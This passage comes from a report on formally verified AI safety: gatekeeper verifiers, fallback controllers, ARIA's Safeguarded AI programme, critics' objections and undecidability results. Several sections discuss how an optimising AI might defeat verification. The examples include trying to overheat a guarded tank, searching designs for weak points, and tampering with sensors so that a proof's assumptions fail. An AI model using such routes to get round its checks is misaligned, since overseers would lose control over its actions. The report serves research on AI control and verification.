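| 82° | 5 | 89° | 90° | Accept |
| 84° | 5 | 91° | 92° | Reject |
| 84° | 3 | 89° | 90° | Accept |
| 88° | 0 | 90° | 91° | Reject, and the fallback takes over at once |

After a rejection, the AI may try again, but if it has no acceptable proposal when the minute begins, the fallback takes over until the verifier accepts one.

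This rule protects the tank indefinitely. Suppose the tank starts at 89° or below. Every setting that the verifier accepts leaves it at 89° or below a minute later, so the fallback will still work then. If the verifier accepts nothing, the fallback lets the tank reach at most 90° before it cools. The same argument applies to the next minute, and it does not depend on the AI's goals or how it chooses its settings. An AI that was trying to overheat the tank could not do it by proposing settings, as long as the three statements in the world model were true. It could still ruin the contents by keeping them cold, because the specification does not forbid that.

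The fallback works like the simple controller in Sha's Simplex architecture. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, describes a version in which the verifier only has to show that the simple controller could still recover the system after the next step or two, which is much easier than predicting everything the AI will ever do. Dalrymple and colleagues would add a runtime monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must shut down or switch to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again.

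On their scales, the tank's specification and world model are both at about level 3, and its proof is at level 10. The method works well here because a thermometer can measure the harm as a single number.

### How a model can be vague and still be sound

The engineers did not describe the chemistry in the tank. Their model sets no limit on how quickly it may cool, and it does not predict the temperature a minute from now. It only rules out temperatures above a certain value. A model of this kind is a *sound over-approximation*, which means that it includes every behaviour that can really occur, and usually many that can't. Write R for the set of behaviours that the real tank can show and M for the set that the model allows. If

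R ⊆ M

and no behaviour in M breaks the specification, then no behaviour in R breaks it either. Astrée relies on the same principle when it overestimates the values that a program's variables can take.

A more precise model can be worse for this purpose. Suppose the tank warms by 0.3 degrees a minute without the heater on most days. A model that always used 0.3 would usually be more accurate than one that only set an upper limit of 1. With the 0.3 model and a reading of 84°, the verifier would accept a setting of 4.4. But on a day when the thermometer read 1 degree low and the tank warmed by 1 degree a minute, the temperature could reach 91.4° before the valve opened.

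*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a real example of a useful model with no proved limit on its error. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, and the robot did not need a proved limit because losing a point does no harm.

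A vague model makes the verifier reject settings that would have been safe. If the engineers knew only that other sources could warm the tank by up to 4 degrees a minute, the rule would become reading + u ≤ 81. A process that had to run at 83° could then never run, so the guarantee, though true, would be useless for that process.

The same trade-off applies to modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They propose listing what each person might do and requiring the verifier to check every possibility on the list. This is sound if the list is complete, but the longer the list, the less the verifier can prove, as with the pilots in the TCAS encounters.

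A world model can also include a chance that it is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million for each minute of the tank's operation, the guaranteed chance of staying below 90° is 99.86% for one day but only 59% for a year of 525,600 minutes. This decline is one reason to approve an AI for short periods. The real chance may be much higher, since an error in the model doesn't necessarily cause overheating, but the proof doesn't establish a higher figure. The formula also needs a value for ε, and for very small values engineers face the same problem as testers who try to measure one failure in a billion hours.

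### What AI has done to the cost of proof

All three aims would require far more proofs than human experts could write. ARIA, a British funding agency, estimates in its call for proposals for such work, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that verifying the seL4 kernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof.

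AI has greatly reduced the work of verifying software, because it is good at searching for proofs and a checker can reject its mistakes. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications for which language models had to write both a program and its proof. Models with no special training for the task produced verified programs for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean. By 2026, AI agents had written and verified a whole program, lean-zip.

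AI can also write machine-checked mathematics. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Nora Ammann, a programme director at ARIA, gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. In 2024 it reached the silver-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by writing formal proofs in Lean. A checker can confirm such a proof however the AI found it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for a formal proof because people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

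These results weaken one of the main reasons to think large proofs about AI systems are impractical. They provide less evidence about specifications and world models. An Olympiad problem is stated exactly, and it needs no world model because its answer depends only on mathematics. The benchmark also gave the models the specifications, so a high score does not show that AI can work out what a program should do.

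For physical systems, researchers hope that AI can find *certificates*, compact mathematical objects that are hard to discover but easy to check. The statement "the tank is at 89° or below at the start of each minute" is a very simple certificate. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, the certificate might be another neural network, trained to give each state of the grid a score that must keep falling until the grid is stable. A small, trusted checker would then confirm that the score always falls.

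### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in the literature is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed the programme, which has run since mid-2024. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, AI systems trained to use them, and applications in industry. ARIA hoped that successful applications would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, a verifier that every output must pass. In April 2025, nine teams across Britain had funding to work on applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

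In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the programme's competition to train specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems because its assumption that the most dangerous kinds of AI might not become openly available had turned out to be false.

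A gatekeeper protects only those who agree to use one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann shifted the programme's emphasis to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. In this report's terms, ARIA moved its main effort from limited effects to secure infrastructure and correct output. Physical systems remain a later goal, including a main controller with a monitor and a backup.

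The cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and proving a piece of software, an independent team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA included the attackers because a specification may be incomplete and the trusted base may rest on false assumptions. This is sensible, because testers of proved software have found most of the faults outside the proofs.

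As of early December 2026, the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. It reports no results from them, which is unsurprising because a team that began on the planned date of 1 September would have completed only one cycle. According to the page, one of the earlier teams has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. That team is now working with companies on possible uses, but the page mentions no deployed system with a guarantee. Other groups in the programme, which ends in late 2027, are still developing the underlying theory. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, this theory is meant to make sound over-approximation possible for a wide range of systems.

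### What exists and what is still a proposal

The evidence is strongest for secure infrastructure and weakest for limited effects.

| Aim | Demonstrated by December 2026 | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Secure infrastructure | Proved components, such as seL4, and vehicles that became much harder to attack | Power grids or whole networks with proved security; processors that refuse to run unproved code |
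| Correct output | AI-written programs and mathematics with machine-checked proofs | Routine proofs for the large, changing programs that companies use |
| Limited effects | Proofs for narrow controllers in simple, well-understood surroundings | A proof that limits what a general-purpose AI can cause |

Supporters sometimes overstate the results for infrastructure. Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that expert attackers "could not break" the software from DARPA's HACMS programme, although the attackers wrote in their own final report that vulnerabilities remained. Proof also doesn't prevent many kinds of attack. ARIA's call excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or use physical leaks from the hardware. ARIA estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software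 would leave most of the losses in place, though preventing a third of them would still be an enormous benefit.

For limited effects, Dalrymple and colleagues give examples ranging from self-driving cars to an AI that would stabilise the climate, and they say that some of these are far from realisation. Their discussion of chatbots shows some of the obstacles. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. A rule that it must never give advice it believes to be harmful would instead require the verifier to have a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs, which they acknowledge is difficult for a black-box system.

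## Whether the record counts against these proposals

Sceptics expect proof to disappoint in AI for the same reasons that it has left gaps elsewhere. Their argument runs like this:

1. A guarantee covers only the property that somebody stated, and only while its assumptions are true.
2. When carefully checked software has failed, the cause has mostly been outside those limits.
3. Advanced AI will affect more of the world than a flight computer does, and what people want from it is harder to define.
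4. Proof will therefore assure less about advanced AI than it does about aircraft, trains and operating systems.

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have made parts of this argument most forcefully. Dickson has written a detailed critique of the plans that Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple and their colleagues put forward. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool with about a million users, is a friendlier critic. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds supports using formal verification alongside other safety methods but thinks that many papers overclaim.

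### Guarantees and their assumptions

Jackson's formula implies that guarantees have limits, and nobody disputes this. Dickson gives the example of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at JPL had used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, so a defective transistor could still have wrecked the rover. Dickson concludes that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world.

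Nora Ammann of ARIA replies that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a proof at least requires people to write them down. That seems right. People who test a chatbot on 10,000 questions assume that users will ask similar ones, and they can be just as wrong. The limits of guarantees are therefore a reason to be modest about any method, and to always list the conditions a guarantee depends on.

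Dickson also asks how a buyer could tell that a machine matches the one described in the proof. Its circuit board might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system. But a signature only shows who vouches for the match, so the buyer still has to trust the chip's maker or send an inspector. Dickson is probably right that such guarantees would need regular physical inspections, but so do airliners, and people still consider certifying them worthwhile.

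The proof shows that the requirement follows from the assumptions, and a runtime monitor checks whether those assumptions are still true. Using a monitor is therefore consistent with promising a guarantee, though some critics find it odd to add one in case the guarantee fails.

### Why the faults were outside the proofs

There is good evidence that the faults in software with proofs are mostly outside the parts that were proved. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols, and the known faults around seL4 were in code or versions that its proofs did not cover. This pattern does not count against the proofs, because proofs that work would also leave faults mostly in the parts they don't cover. Judging how much the proofs helped requires knowing how many faults remain.

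According to Dickson, Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those numbers, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Proofs about software may be able to address most of the danger from an AI that can act only by sending commands to other computers, but when an AI advises people, most of the danger is in how they act on the advice.

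The famous accidents are weaker evidence about proof, because the software on Qantas 72, the 737 MAX and Ariane 5 was certified but not proved. They are still relevant because experienced engineers with a narrow task got a requirement or an assumption wrong, and it would have been wrong whichever method they had used to check the code. People who write requirements for a general-purpose AI have a harder job, and they don't have decades of accident reports to learn from.

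### How accurate a world model has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme does not require a proof about the AI itself, but it does require a world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the model matches reality. Dickson thinks self-driving cars are a fair test. Companies have spent heavily on them and lives depend on them, yet their world models are rough approximations and no car comes with a formal guarantee that it won't crash. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data needed to start building a precise model. Scientists at Google took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

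Ammann answers that a model which only sets limits, like the chemical tank's, does not need a complete description of the starting state. A technician could test the tank's three statements, and they are far easier to judge than an AI's weights, so moving the problem from the weights to the statements was worthwhile in that case. This argument gets weaker as the model gets broader. For a chatbot, the statements would have to be about people, and limits loose enough to be true of everybody would probably rule out every useful reply.

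The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Ammann says the approach suits fields with solid science behind them, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not problems that depend on what individual people do. She does not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots. This strengthens another objection, that supporters use examples from closed, well-understood systems to show that proof is feasible, but examples of general AI to show that it is necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees could together protect a great deal, especially critical infrastructure.

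However, narrow guarantees about the parts of a system do not by themselves guarantee that the whole is safe. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, point out that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. They cite an experiment in which combinations of language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for models on their own. The self-driving van Alice also failed because of an interaction between components. Verification would have to cover these interactions as well as the parts.

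### Defining harm

Tegmark and Omohundro's idea that DNA synthesisers should require a proof of safety has attracted the most criticism. Hatfield-Dodds says it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would mean simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one exceptionally simple cell's life.

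Omohundro replies that the proposed machine would only have to refuse any DNA sequence missing from a list approved by a biosafety board, not work out which DNA is safe for people. Ammann suggests a broader test that would block any sequence that might produce something able to enter human cells. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is beyond present capabilities.

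The list is the more convincing answer, because a computer can check instantly and exactly whether a sequence is on it. But the board must still judge the biology when it decides what to approve, and the proof shows only that the machine makes what the board approved. Tegmark and Omohundro did ask, in their own example, for a proof that a design was harmless to people, so the critics did not invent the stronger claim. Omohundro has replaced it with a weaker one that engineers might be able to prove.

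Some harms have no agreed definition for a board to apply. Franco and Gershenson describe a program that damages Bob but spares Alice, who may consider it safe. Both may approve of a program that hurts Eve, whom neither has thought about. Even a proof that a program never damages other software would have to cover everything the program might interact with, including undiscovered bugs in other people's software.

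### Short guarantees and direct threat analysis

Dickson expects any guarantee about a physical system to cover only a short period. Ammann thinks a short period may be enough if a backup controller is ready to take over. This works if the harm appears quickly and the backup can stop it. A one-minute guarantee is long enough for the tank, but it doesn't help with an AI that publishes a document, because a backup controller can't make people forget what they have read. If the harm takes years to develop, thousands of successive one-minute guarantees may all hold true before it appears.

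Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why they think it would or wouldn't happen. Ammann wants a portfolio of methods, and argues that an advantage of a written specification is that outsiders can audit it.

The aircraft cases give some support to both threat analysis and model search. Before Qantas 72, analysts had considered the right kind of fault but wrongly concluded that the design could handle it. A search of a small model would have exposed the error. With MCAS, a search would have found a hazard that Boeing had already listed, but Boeing lacked a realistic test of its pilots. Threat analysis seems the better use of time while nobody knows what to assume. Once the assumptions are clear and the difficulty is the number of combinations, an automated search will do better.

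### Cheaper proofs and systems designed for them

AI also differs from older software in ways that favour proof. Many of the gaps in past verification were due to cost. The analysts of Remote Agent lacked the resources to check the rest of the executive, and in 2009 Airbus knew of no affordable way to prove a whole avionics program correct. If AI writes proofs cheaply, engineers can also cover the connecting code and prove everything again after each change.

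Making proofs easier to produce helps much less when the requirement is wrong. Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems, but doubted that it would transform the writing of models and specifications before superintelligence arrived. Progress since then has not settled the question. For example, AI agents wrote lean-zip and its proofs, but no theorems covered its archive reader. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will suggest statements for a model and find surprising consequences of a draft, while people decide what to accept. This is plausible because a model checker did something similar for the TCAS II specification in the 1990s. The danger is that AI will produce specifications faster than people can read them.

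Omohundro's main reply to the sceptics is that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, rather than having to verify whatever software already exists. Hatfield-Dodds says that the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, are far beyond what verification tools can handle. Ammann largely agrees, which is why the proposals involve checking the AI's outputs instead.

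One version of this design would restrict AI to producing tools and programs that come with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and adds that a tool becomes an agent as soon as somebody puts it in a loop and connects it to a robot. Omohundro answers that an AI that takes a precise problem and returns a proved solution can solve any problem people want solved. That claim is hard to believe, since people often can't state their problem precisely. Omohundro's answer to the point about loops is better. He proposes that the infrastructure itself reject commands that lack a proof, but this protects only the machines that have such a check, and hardly any do.

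### Chance faults and deliberate search

The most serious difference from the historical cases counts against the proposals. A capable AI optimising for a goal might find a weak point in a design if exploiting it would help with that goal, whereas radiation, worn brakes and tired pilots do not look for weak points. The AI could do this without malice if its search were thorough enough.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) measured how much this matters for toy programs. He randomly generated 2.2 million programs of 4 to 24 instructions and called a program unsafe if it ever performed one forbidden operation. About 1.6% were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it hadn't performed the forbidden operation by then. With 8 steps, this test wrongly passed 30% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs. With 64 steps, it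 wrongly passed only two programs in the whole collection, and with 128 it wrongly passed none.

Pérez-Acle then built a program for each of eight checking methods, designed to make that method's verdict wrong. The one method that ran every program for its full time limit was right every time. The other seven were quicker but were wrong every time, at all eight time limits he tried. The results show that a test can be nearly perfect on random cases and useless on cases chosen to defeat it, though he warns that the figures do not estimate how real AI agents behave.

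*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI research in general. Most of the field tries to improve average performance, whereas a safety claim has to limit the worst case, even one that an adversary or the AI itself causes. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than the 99.9% score.

A deliberate search for flaws undermines testing more than proof, because a proof about every input holds no matter who chooses the input. This is why Omohundro thinks the critics have the implication backwards. He claims that a complex system without a proof probably has holes and that powerful AI will find them, but he does not claim that proof makes safety easy.

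The weak point is the assumptions that the proof relies on. "The thermometer is wrong by at most 1 degree" is a reasonable assumption if only age and weather affect the thermometer. If the AI can influence it in a way the engineers did not model, their statistics on faulty thermometers no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula (1 − ε)^n has the same weakness, because it needs a limit ε on the chance of a model error at each step, and a search has no fixed error rate. There have already been small warnings of this kind. For example, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which its author had found with AI help.

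One defence is to give the AI fewer choices. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a solution is the *only* correct one, so that the AI could only give that answer or decline, which is at most one bit of influence. But few practical problems have a single solution. Programmers can write the same program in countless ways, and proving that a version is the shortest possible, for example, could be much harder than proving that it works. Ammann would accept a looser rule that limits how much choice the AI has.

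### What follows from the argument

The premises are broadly true, but the conclusion needs a comparison. It follows if it means that a proof will establish less about everything a general-purpose AI might cause than a proof establishes about a train's position, because a train is confined to its track.

The failures of verified software don't show that proof will do worse than the alternatives. Tests and expert reviews also depend on the right requirements and assumptions, and an opponent can get past tests by picking an input nobody tried. Proof may still be worth paying for. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, and Hatfield-Dodds would keep formal verification as one of several methods. They disagree about how much of the danger it can address, and the record can't settle that with a figure because it includes no case of a general-purpose AI behind a gatekeeper.

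### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers make a different case against verifying AI, based on theorems about what no computer can do. The classic result is Rice's theorem of 1953. Write φ_x for the function that program x computes, and let P be a set of such functions, for instance those that count as safe. If some programs compute a function in P and others do not, then

no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether φ_x is in P

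The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Given any program M, we can build a new program that runs M and then, if M stops, does something unsafe. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever. A checker that was always right about safety could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

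Pérez-Acle gives the example of a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe will stay shut forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but mathematicians had not proved the conjecture when he wrote in November 2026. The program is easy to read, but nobody can certify it without settling the conjecture.

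Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. An engineer needs only a proof about the program at hand, and can write that program so that the proof is easy. For example, a program that just loads a number and returns it obviously never opens a safe. The seL4 kernel is much harder to verify, but its developers proved it correct.

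A gatekeeper also has the option of refusing. Let P now be the set of safe programs, O the programs that it must allow because people need them, and A the programs that it does allow. It does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

so it never has to judge every program correctly. Pérez-Acle's example from current practice is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel. It accepts only programs that it can prove safe, and rejects some harmless ones. The cost of undecidability is then lost usefulness, and nothing dangerous gets through as long as the gatekeeper's own rules are sound.

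Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make the same point about AI. No method can assess an arbitrary AI, but developers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned ones from parts and operations that they have already proved. Their simplest design runs a judge on each output and substitutes a harmless default when the judge rejects it. They admit that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. They also warn that an agent running in a loop may never stop, in which case its output may never reach the judge and its alignment becomes undecidable again. They propose building the agent so that it always stops after a limited number of steps, which makes its alignment decidable, though not necessarily in a practical amount of time.

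### The premises of the newer impossibility papers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 claim broader limits. Most of their proofs are valid, but they concern a requirement that engineers don't have to impose.

Some of them require a method that misses no compliant case. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that any fixed verifier that never makes a false claim has a level of complexity above which it cannot certify compliant cases. Pérez-Acle shows that if such a verifier is n bits long, it misses a safe program of roughly n bits. That program searches for its own certificate and misbehaves only if it finds one. It never does, so it is safe, but nobody would need such a program. Hasan concludes that developers should supply proofs for individual cases, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

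Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that an AI cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. It depends on their definitions:

- A *safe* system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- A *trusted* system is one that people assume to be safe.
- An *AGI* can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

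In the simplest version of their argument, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that runs the AI on the program's own code. If the AI answers that the program will stop, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. A safe AI, meaning one that never gives a false answer, therefore cannot answer that the program will stop, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the AI to be safe can prove this in a few lines, so a human has solved a problem that the AI cannot. The reasoning is sound, but this definition of "safe" has nothing to do with harm, and an AI that cured every disease would not count as an AGI because it could not answer this one question about itself. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that real systems may rely on more practical definitions.

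In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that exhaustive search can in principle check a single fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. He adds that when an AI rewrites itself, under certain conditions no algorithm can decide, for every starting program, whether the next rewrite will preserve a safety property. He infers that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate.

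A small example shows that that inference fails. In this example, a program is safe if it answers every input with a number, and each version creates the next by a fixed rule. If a version answers input 0 with an even number, the next version adds 2 to every answer. Otherwise, the next version never answers anything. This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it preserves safety from some starting points and destroys it from others. If the first program always answers 0, its successors always answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. The program never stops changing, but every version is safe because the answers stay even. A designer can choose the starting point and the rule, and can also require a new proof before each rewrite takes effect.

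He also argues that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor, without end. That may be true of a supervisor that has to work out the AI's behaviour for itself, but a proof checker doesn't have to, because the AI supplies the proof.

Franco and Gershenson study the case closest to current practice, a language model that can write and run programs. If its tools have unlimited time, no algorithm can predict for every such agent whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory, values and running time, the question becomes decidable but *PSPACE-complete*, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst case. A verifier that can only watch the agent may have to examine every possible state of the agent's memory, which is about 10^20 states for a memory of 20 entries with ten possible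 values each.

This is a strong argument against trying to certify whatever agent a company has built. It is much weaker against a gatekeeper that accepts only programs with proofs, because the agent then has to stay within what the gatekeeper can check. Franco and Gershenson reply that such approaches work only if people can first specify the danger. They are right, but that is the old problem of writing requirements, not a theorem about computation.

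The historical argument and the impossibility results do not reinforce each other much. No accident in the record happened because a question was undecidable. For example, an ordinary search or test could have found the faults behind Qantas 72 and Ariane 5.

### Grading the claims

How far the record supports a claim about an AI system depends mostly on what has to be true outside the proof.

| Claim | What it depends on besides the proof | Support from the record |
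|---|---|---|
| "This code has no buffer overflow" | The proof checker or analyser, the compiler, the runtime and the hardware | Strong, from seL4 and Astrée |
| "This program meets its specification" | The same, and a specification that says what people meant | Strong for programs of up to about 100,000 lines, such as the software of Line 14 |
| "This machine obeys only approved commands" | Hardware that nobody has tampered with, and a good list | Good for small checking programs, thin for whole machines |
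| "This tank will stay below 90°C" | Limits on the surroundings that engineers can measure | Good while the limits hold, but Ariane 5 shows how easily a change can break them |
| "These vehicles will not collide" | The behaviour of people and other machines | Weak, as Überlingen and the ACAS Xu prototype show |
| "This AI will stay safe however it rewrites itself" | A rule that allows only safe changes | Very thin, since the nearest precedent is automatic re-proving of ordinary code |
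| "This AI will do no harm" | A definition of harm, and a model of everyone the AI might affect | None |

The last grade means that nobody has yet written the claim in a form that a proof checker could accept or reject. Successes elsewhere therefore do not support it, but the grade does not mean that anyone has refuted it. A developer who makes such a claim may well have a sound proof of another claim higher in the table, and it is worth asking which one.
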